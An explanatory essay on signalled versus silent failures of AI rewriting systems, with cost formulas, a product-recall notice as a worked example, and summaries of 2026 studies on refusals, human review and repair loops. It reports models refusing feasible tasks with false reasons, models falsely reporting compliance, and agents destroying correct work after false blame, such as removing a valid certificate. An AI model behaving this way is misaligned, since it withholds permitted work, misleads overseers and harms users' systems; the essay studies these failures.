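Two systems can have the same error rate and still differ in how far a user can rely on them. Suppose each fails on 50 of 1,000 recall notices. The first announces every failure, so the company redoes those 50 and publishes the other 950. The second returns all 1,000 as if they were correct. The company then has to check every notice or accept that about 50 faulty ones will reach the public. At three minutes per notice, checking takes 50 hours and will not find every fault.

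The first system saves that work only because a notice without a warning is safe to publish. At the same failure rate of 5%, about 0.5% of the notices without a warning would be faulty if the system announced 90% of its failures, and 2.6% if it announced half. A company that could tolerate five faulty notices in 1,000 might skip the full check at the lower rate, but not at the higher one.

### Components that stop when they fail

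Engineers of fault-tolerant computers, which have to keep working when a part breaks, distinguished silent failures from announced ones decades ago. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts after an internal failure, before the effects become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) lists three properties of such a processor: it halts instead of passing on a wrong result, other processors can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another processor can take over the work. An ordinary processor may carry on after a failure and send wrong results to components that then act on them.

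A model that refuses a rewrite and says so has the first two properties. It also has the third, because the source is still intact and someone else can rewrite it. A model that returns a faulty notice without comment behaves like the ordinary processor.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A failure is "signaled" if the system detects it and warns the user, and "unsignaled" otherwise. The paper's term "silent failure" means that the system delivers nothing at all, which is closer to a refusal than to a silent violation.

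Real processors do not stop reliably when they fail, so Schneider showed how to combine ordinary processors to approximate one that does. To tolerate one fault, his design runs the same program on two processors and keeps a copy of the stored data on each of three others. If the two runs disagree about what to store, the storage processors signal a halt. The combination can still give wrong output if more parts fail than the design allows for, and Schneider notes that no finite amount of hardware can rule this out.

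A user can do something similar with a model by having a program release a rewrite only if it passes a set of checks. The program then blocks a notice that is missing its lot number, regardless of the model's reply, but a notice that is missing "only if opened" still goes out unless one of the checks can detect the omission.

Schneider's method of comparing two runs would work less well for rewriting tasks, because two correct paraphrases also differ. It also relies on processors failing independently, whereas the models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tended to repeat a failure across several attempts at the same prompt.

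### A cost formula

The average cost of failures per rewrite depends on five quantities:

- p, the share of rewrites that fail
- a, the share of failures that the system announces
- c, the share of unannounced failures that the user's checks catch
- R, the cost of redoing a failed rewrite
- E, the cost of an error that gets through

cost = p × [aR + (1 − a)(cR + (1 − c)E)]

Each failure that the system announces or a check catches adds R to the user's loss, and every other failure adds E. The formula leaves out the resources the checks use, including any time they waste on faultless rewrites.

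Take two invented systems. System A fails on 10% of rewrites and always says so, and each failure costs 1 unit to redo. System B fails on only 4% but never says so, and each error that gets through costs 50 units. Without any checks, the costs per rewrite are:

A: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 units

B: 0.04 × 50 = 2.00 units

B fails less than half as often as A but costs 20 times as much. B would be cheaper only if a silent error cost less than 2.5 units, because at 2.5 units its expected cost (0.04 × 2.5 = 0.10) equals A's.

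If a check catches a quarter of B's failures, about what the pipeline of presence checks achieved for omissions in clinical notes, B's cost falls to 0.04 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 50), or 1.51 units. The check saves 0.49 units per rewrite, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. Even a free check would have to catch about 97% of B's failures to bring B's cost down to A's.

| Cost of an error that gets through | System A | System B, no check | System B, check catches a quarter |
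|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 units | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 units | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 25 units | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 50 units | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.51 |

When an error costs 25 units, using B without checks costs as much as redoing every rewrite. If errors cost more than that and redoing a rewrite means that a person writes the notice, the company would be better off without the model.

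Avizienis et al. grade failures on a similar scale. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if it is orders of magnitude larger. One recall notice can contain both kinds. The unrequested advice to consult a doctor might cause some needless appointments, while a missing lot number could leave people drinking from contaminated cartons. The company should therefore estimate E separately for each requirement and put most of its checking effort where an undetected error would do the most harm.

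### How often models announce a failure

The letter-avoidance task in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gives the clearest figures on how often models announce a failure rather than fail silently. Vasileva sorted 5,267 failures by type. In 989 (19%), the model said the task was infeasible, and in 4,022 (76%), it attempted the text and used the forbidden letter. In most of the remaining 256, the model restated the rule and used the letter in doing so.

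| Model | All failures | Refused | Used the letter in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 56 | 144 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 28 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 511 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro account for 85% of the refusals, while six of the 15 models never refused. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B failed about equally often, but at the invented example's costs of 1 unit for a refusal and 50 for a violation in the text, GPT-5.2's failures would cost 2,943 units and Llama's 25,550. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed less than a sixth as often as GPT-5.2, but its 76 violations would cost 3,800 units, more than GPT-5.2's total.

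These prices are only illustrative, since a program can find a forbidden letter immediately. The calculation also treats every violation in the text as silent, although Vasileva's categories do not record whether the model added a caveat.

Reading only the start of a text is a poor check for such violations. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro attempted the text and failed, the forbidden letter typically first appeared about 40% of the way through, whereas in DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures it typically appeared within the first 1% or so.

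Results on letter avoidance also overstate how often some models announce their failures in general. Of all the feasible tasks they failed, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half and GPT-5.5 refused 17%, while the Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused less than 1%. Vasileva attributes the differences to how developers train models to refuse, rather than to a signal of difficulty that all models share. If that is right, users cannot assume that a model's next version will announce as many of its failures.

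### Tasks that no model can complete

Vasileva's test also includes 444 logically impossible tasks, such as writing a text that avoids the letter "e" but includes the word "telephone". No reply can meet every constraint, so any text that a model returns without comment is a silent violation. The scores record which constraint each model broke, but not how often the models told the user about it.

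Models were consistent in which constraints they broke. When told to include certain words and to avoid a letter in them, models included the words in at least 73% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. Adding as many as six compatible constraints barely changed this. When told to include numbers as digits and to use no digits, models usually used no digits, so the required numbers were missing. In longer lists of constraints that could not all be met, exact counts were among the most often broken. Depending on the number of constraints, models met an exact word count in 2% to 7% of these tasks but included the required words in 53% to 73%.

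If this pattern carries over to rewriting, a model given 20 words for the recall notice would be more likely to exceed the limit than to drop a lot number. The company would be better off with that failure, because it could catch it immediately with a word count. A condition such as "only if opened" may be less safe than a lot number, since none of Vasileva's constraints concerned meaning. Niimi's models also showed the opposite tendency, changing details of real papers to satisfy a visible rule about journals.

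### What human reviewers catch

If the model does not announce its failures, a person has to find them, and people miss many errors in fluent drafts. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. On average, they left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one dealt with all four.

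In a survey, 90% of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. Readers have no reason to become more careful after an error they don't notice, so their trust can stay high however many errors they miss.

Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and conclude that omissions are especially hard for judge models but not for reviewers in general. Four faulty drafts are too few to settle that. The experiment was also a simulation in a single hospital system, and the physicians were answering patients, not comparing a rewrite with its source. Someone checking a rewritten recall notice can put it beside the original, which may make errors easier to find.

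If a reviewer caught a third of System B's failures, its cost would fall from 2.00 to about 1.35 units per rewrite. That justifies a review costing up to 0.65 units per rewrite, but the reviewer would still miss about 27 faulty texts in every 1,000 rewrites.

In real use, clinicians seem to accept fewer drafts without changes than the experiment might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. The drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of that editing may have been cutting, which doesn't necessarily involve checking the facts.

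In a pilot at the University of California, Davis Health, an AI system drafted clinical notes for clinicians to sign. According to Medical Economics (2026), 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors, and clinicians signed nearly 15% without editing them. They may still have read those notes, since a correct note needs no changes. But if serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about eight of every 1,000 notes in the pilot would have entered the record with a serious error and no corrections. People are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, according to the article.

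### When refusals and warnings cost too much

The case for announced failure weakens if a model refuses work it could have done. GPT-5.5 took the same letter-avoidance tasks as GPT-5.2 and failed only 58 times, so it must have avoided the letter in more than 380 of the 443 tasks GPT-5.2 refused. Users could tell from GPT-5.2's refusals that there was no usable text, but the reason given was usually false. A user who believed the task was impossible might have dropped a requirement that a better model, or a person, could have met.

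The cost formula covers needless refusals, since each one counts as an announced failure and costs R. How much they matter depends on the cost of a silent error. If a silent error costs 50 units, System A would cost less than an unchecked System B even if A refused every request (1.00 unit against 2.00). If it costs 5 units, B costs 0.20, so A loses its advantage once it refuses more than 20% of requests. For an informal email that the sender will read anyway, a silent error may cost less than a refusal.

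A user can overlook a warning and publish the text anyway, which can't happen when the model refuses to write it. If users overlooked about 39% of System A's warnings, its cost would rise from 0.10 to 2.00 units, the same as System B's.

Users are more likely to ignore warnings when many of them are false. Suppose a model fails on 4% of rewrites and warns about every failure, but also warns about 20% of its good rewrites. In 1,000 rewrites, the user sees 40 justified warnings and 192 false ones. Only about one warning in six points to a real fault, so the user may reasonably stop reading them.

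There is little direct evidence on how often people ignore warnings about rewrites. An opinion piece in KevinMD (2026) draws a parallel with electronic health records, where it says constant alerts got physicians into the habit of clicking past warnings without reading them. The parallel is plausible, but the piece does not measure the effect.

Users may also prefer an imperfect draft to no draft. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful and 80% said that they reduced mental effort. The measured time savings are more modest. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the gain at about 20 seconds per message and cautions that the effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer correcting a draft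 than they would have spent writing the reply. A sentence-by-sentence comparison would take longer than the 20 seconds saved, so a user who needs one should include that time when judging whether the draft saves any.

A draft with a specific warning avoids much of this conflict. If the model returns the faulty recall notice with the warning "This version leaves out 'only if opened'", the company has a nearly finished text and can restore the condition in seconds. If the model refuses, the company has to start again. Both are announced failures, but R is far lower for the draft with a warning.

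Users can ask the model to report any requirement it failed to meet, and should ask for that report outside the rewritten text so that it isn't published with the notice. However, the false "compliant" marks in DriftBench suggest that a model may report nothing even when it has broken a requirement. If a program can check a requirement, the warning should come from the program. A message such as "lot 4482 missing" appears only when the number is absent, so the user has good reason to act on it.

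## Repairing a rewrite that failed a check

When a check finds a fault, the user can ask the model to correct it. In a repair loop, the check reports the broken constraint, the model revises the draft, and the check tests every constraint again, including those the previous draft met. The loop ends when a draft passes every test or the model runs out of attempts.

Testing everything again matters because a repair can break something else. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback after each failed attempt at tasks such as following instructions and writing code. Of 842 revisions, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed part of it and 22% addressed none. Many of those that addressed all of it still failed because they broke a requirement the previous draft had met. This happened most in tasks with several requirements, which careful rewriting requests usually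 have.

### When the feedback is complete and correct

A repair can fail because the feedback was poor or because the model did not act on it properly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated the second cause by having programs report every remaining violation after each draft. They tested 19 models on three families of constraints, with 480 writing tasks in each:

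- Exact length: the text must have an exact number of words and contain certain words or phrases, usually three to five.
- Lexical: given words must appear in the text, in some tasks at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a range of lengths.

Each model wrote a first draft and could then revise it up to eight times. Revision stopped once a draft met every constraint at once, and final joint success is the share of tasks in which this happened. The table shows results for six of the models.

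| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Average of the final rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
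| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Under the same feedback rules, average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8% across systems. The two strongest systems almost never hit an exact word count on the first draft but almost always did after revision. One revision was often not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had met the exact-length constraints in 32.4% of tasks after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. In CSE, retries and self-correction let a model satisfy only one or two more constraints, though the tasks were different.

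These tasks required new text, so the models had no source to preserve, and the programs did not check meaning. An extra analysis suggests that some repairs met the length requirement but made the text worse. For Llama 3.1 70B, exact-length success fell from 88.1% to 42.1% when Jiang and colleagues also required no rise in an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences. Even a tiny rise counted as a failure, so the drop overstates the damage. Still, the result is a good reason to reread a notice after the model adjusts its length.

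### Revising the same draft

Jiang and colleagues tested whether some models succeed more often only because their first drafts are better, by giving different models the same first drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 85.4% of the drafts written by GLM-4 9B, while GLM-4 9B repaired only 8.3% of them. Llama led in all six comparisons with other small models, by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points. A user whose model cannot fix its own draft may therefore do better by giving the draft to another model than by asking the same model to try again.

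The researchers also measured how far ten small open models moved when told to add or remove a given number of words. If a draft has W words and the target is N, then:

error = W − N

requested change = N − W

Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to cut and added too few when asked to expand. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged, whether asked to cut 10 words or add 20. Llama 3.1 8B moved the word count in the right direction 90.1% of the time, but in 21.1% of cases it ended up further from the target than it started. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more accurate.

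When the constraint is an upper limit on length, cutting too much is more dangerous than cutting too little because the draft still passes the length check. If a model has to cut six words from a 95-word recall notice and cuts 20, the extra 14 may include a required item.

### Finding the right fault

When a program can check a constraint, the best models of 2026 can nearly always repair the violations it flags. The violations that remain are mainly those the check missed. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for facts such as molecular formulas. Models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors the checker flagged, so the overall gain depended almost entirely on how many it flagged.

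The share of faulty texts that a loop repairs is the detection rate multiplied by the repair rate. The pipeline of presence checks for clinical notes caught 24.6% of omissions. If a model repaired 99% of those, the loop would fix 24.4% of all omissions. A perfect repairer would add only 0.2 percentage points, while doubling the detection rate would double the number of repairs.

The feedback also has to identify what is wrong. Yen and colleagues tested repeated attempts at tasks that required specialist knowledge. The best later attempt met 73.8% of the requirements that the first had missed when the critic knew the grading criteria, but 36.8% when it did not. Starting again with no feedback achieved 36.5%, so the uninformed criticism barely helped. For the recall notice, "The source limits the risk of illness to opened cartons, and the draft does not" should therefore work much better than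 "Something is missing, please revise."

### What a false alarm can damage

A check that wrongly flags a good rewrite wastes the user's time and can lead the model to spoil the text. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models acting as agents responded when someone falsely blamed their correct work for a problem. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent either took over finished work or did the work itself, and the researchers scored only runs in which the work was correct before the accusation. The accusation did not say what to change, and the agent could not access the facts that would have settled it, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence.

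Instead, the agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax M2.7. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website fault on a security certificate that had been correctly approved. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed, then removed the certificate, which took down the site's secure connection. The same model had the highest success rate in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where the feedback was always right. A model that readily acts on criticism can therefore be very good at repairing errors and still damage correct work when the criticism is wrong.

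Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the change. Stronger models often cited evidence that the work was correct and then damaged it anyway. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11.5% of its runs, more than half of the runs in which it caused damage.

The yes/no judge that produced 85 correct and 257 false flags in 1,000 texts illustrates how this could affect rewriting. If a model damaged 12.5% of the wrongly flagged texts, the loop would create about 32 new faulty texts, and at 60% it would create about 154. The true figures are probably lower because a rewriting model has the source and can check each flag against it.

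Repairs can introduce errors even when the checker has reference documents. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had one model answer 160 questions and another check each claim against the guidelines. The system then rewrote the rejected claims. When the researchers reviewed the first round of rejections by hand, only 45% to 51% were true errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. The loop still reduced true errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but the corrections had introduced 35% of those that remained. The checker's approval did not guarantee a correct answer, although 85% to 95% of the loops ended with it.

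Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, give a rule for deciding whether a repair is worth attempting. Let m be the share of requirements that the draft misses, f the share of those that a repair recovers, and d the share of satisfied requirements that it damages. The expected change in the share of requirements met is:

G = mf − (1 − m)d

A repair fixes more requirements than it breaks only if m, the share of requirements the draft misses, is greater than d / (f + d), where f is the share of missed requirements the repair recovers and d is the share of satisfied ones it damages. When three open models answered financial questions and were then given a general instruction to check and revise their answers, they recovered 8.1% of missed requirements and damaged 6.7% of satisfied ones. At those rates, a repair helps on balance only if the draft misses more than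 45% of its requirements. The faulty recall notice misses three of its 12 requirements, or 25%, so a general request to "check and improve" it would probably break more requirements than it fixed.

Guo and colleagues did better by predicting which drafts needed repair, directing the model to a particular passage, and limiting its edits. The model could only add text to fix an omission and could only replace the affected passage to fix other errors. This method fixed 14.6% of the requirements that the drafts had missed but broke 2.1% of those they had satisfied. Both rates include drafts that the method left unchanged.

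Requiring evidence before a change also helps. In two of the models tested by Mao and colleagues, the rate of damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2% when the agent had to present new, checkable evidence before reversing finished work. It fell to 10.8% when software blocked irreversible changes after signs that the agent had wrongly accepted blame or overlooked evidence. The equivalent in a rewriting loop is to have the model quote the relevant source passage before it changes anything. If the checker calls a sentence unsupported and the model finds its support in the source, the sentence should stay.

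### When a loop stalls

The clearest sign of a stalled loop is a repeated draft. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 78.7% to 90.2% of failed loops, depending on the constraint family, contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. More than half of the exact-length failures ended with three identical drafts in a row. Others cycled among two to four versions.

Repetition also predicted later failure. Among exact-length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, a model that had only repeated itself had about 95% lower odds of succeeding in the next four than one that had never done so, after adjusting for factors such as the remaining error. This does not prove that repetition causes failure, but a user can treat it as a signal to stop, and a program can detect it instantly by comparing drafts. When the researchers extended 144 failed loops to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded,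 ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

One possible cause is that the model copies from its own failed attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that issued a faulty command to a software tool and then saw the error message. They repeated the exact command in 19% of cases, though they had never chosen it before the failed attempt appeared in the conversation. Most of the effect came from having the command in the conversation, regardless of what the error message said.

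Deleting the earlier conversation can stop a model from copying its failed draft, but the new draft often fails too. Jiang and colleagues tested this on stalled exact-length tasks, keeping only the request, the current draft and the latest feedback. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft, and GLM-4 9B became 49 points more likely. Final success rose less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. With other models and constraints, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common. Trying a fresh session once takes little effort.

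Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that models became more lenient checkers when their conversation already contained a completed check and repair. They raised 9% to 25% fewer false alarms but showed no clear improvement in telling good work from bad, so they might also miss more real faults. Running each check in a new session keeps the standard the same from one round to the next.

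### Four ways out

**Retrying from the source** discards the faulty draft and any damage from earlier repairs. It suits a short text or a draft with many faults. However, the new version can lose items that the old one kept, so it needs the full set of checks. Adding an instruction that addresses the known fault, such as "keep the condition 'only if opened'", at least gives the model information it lacked the first time.

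**Patching one passage** protects the rest of the draft. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts in which the model can replace one block of up to 40 lines. A program accepts the patch only if the document still compiles and every citation and number appears in an approved record. Otherwise, it restores the last good version. The program has to restrict the edit, since general file tools did not prevent damage in DELEGATE-52.

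Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short articles and compared scripted repairs. The patches preserved an unrelated sentence in all 192 cases and the section rewrites in none, but this was by design, because the script for the rewrites always changed that sentence. In the more informative tests with real models, the program accepted 75% of Qwen3.7 Plus's patches. It rejected the rest because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. A short instruction on how to remove a line raised acceptance to 100%, but the share of accepted patches that fully fixed the fault by Yang's strict test fell from 93.8% to 84.9%.

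The program can also accept a wrong patch. In one case, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim, and the program accepted the change because the citation was in the record. When the program rejects a patch, the system rewrites the whole section instead, which brings back the original risk. Yang is affiliated with the company that uses PatchWrite in its product.

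**A program can restore the lost text** without further help from the model. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, use this as a last resort when rewriting résumés. Their program counts the jobs and the bullet points under each one before and after the rewrite. It rejects a version that loses a job or more than one bullet point from any job, and the next request states the exact numbers required. After three failures, the program merges the best rewrite with the original. It copies back any missing job, and if a job has too few bullet points, it adds some from the end of the original list.

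That rule restores the number of bullet points but not necessarily their content. Suppose a job had eight bullet points and the model dropped the first three. The program adds the original sixth, seventh and eighth to the remaining five, so the job has eight again, but the last three appear twice and the first three are still missing. The merge would be safer if it matched bullet points by content.

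In tests on 25 invented résumés, the system with all its defences reduced detected faults from 1.7–5.4 per résumé to 0.04–0.24. Most of the original faults were references to cloud services that the person had never used. The same program removed and counted these references, so their disappearance is not independent evidence. The tests also don't show whether the merge works, because none of the undefended rewrites lost enough bullet points to trigger it. In the simplest setting, prompt instructions alone removed every detected fault.

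Text copied from the source can also replace an unsupported claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three treatments for 3,014 claims that a checker had marked for repair. Deleting them left 62.0% of all the claims in the answers, and substituting source text where possible left 71.6%. Having a model rewrite them, with a final check and source text as a fallback, left 79.3%. The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, but only 913 passed the final check. In the recall notice, deleting the advice about a doctor loses nothing, but deleting "The drink will cause stomach illness" would remove the mention of the hazard. The source sentence is a safe replacement there, even if it is less plain.

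**Handing the draft to a person** is the right choice when the source is ambiguous or no version can meet every demand. Yang mentions another manuscript tool, PaperJury, whose reviews can end by marking a problem as one the author must resolve. The person should receive the best draft so far, the constraint it breaks and the changes already tried, so that they don't have to try them again.

### Two rounds with the recall notice

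With the original limit of under 90 words, the recall notice is easy to repair, since the corrected version has 73. Suppose the company also wants a text message of at most 25 words that keeps all eight items. A program inserts the dates and phone number exactly as the company writes them, so the model cannot abbreviate them. The first draft has 25 words:

> Larkmere Oat Drink lots 4471 and 4482, sold from 3 March to 21 April 2026, are being recalled because they may cause illness. Do not taste the drink. Refunds are available until 30 June 2026. The phone number is 0808 157 0142.

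The rewrite fails the presence check because the condition is missing. In the first round, the model changes the second sentence to "Illness possible, only if opened", which brings the message to 28 words. That is three words too long to pass the length check, so in the second round the model deletes "Do not taste".

| Draft | Words | "Only if opened" | "Do not taste" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 25 | Missing | Present |
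| After round 1 | 28 | Present | Present |
| After round 2 | 25 | Present | Missing |

A loop that rechecked only the reported faults would now pass the message, because the condition is back and the length is right. Running all the checks again shows that the warning is missing. If the loop continues, the model may restore the warning, exceed the limit again and then cut something else. Writing "Don't" for "Do not" saves one word, which still leaves the message two words over the limit.

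The program should therefore stop and ask the company to choose: "The eight items do not fit in 25 words. The shortest complete draft has 27. You can raise the limit or leave out an item." If the company has already said that the limit may be exceeded, the program can release the 27-word version and report its length. Without that instruction, neither the model nor the program has a basis for deciding whether customers can do without the warning.
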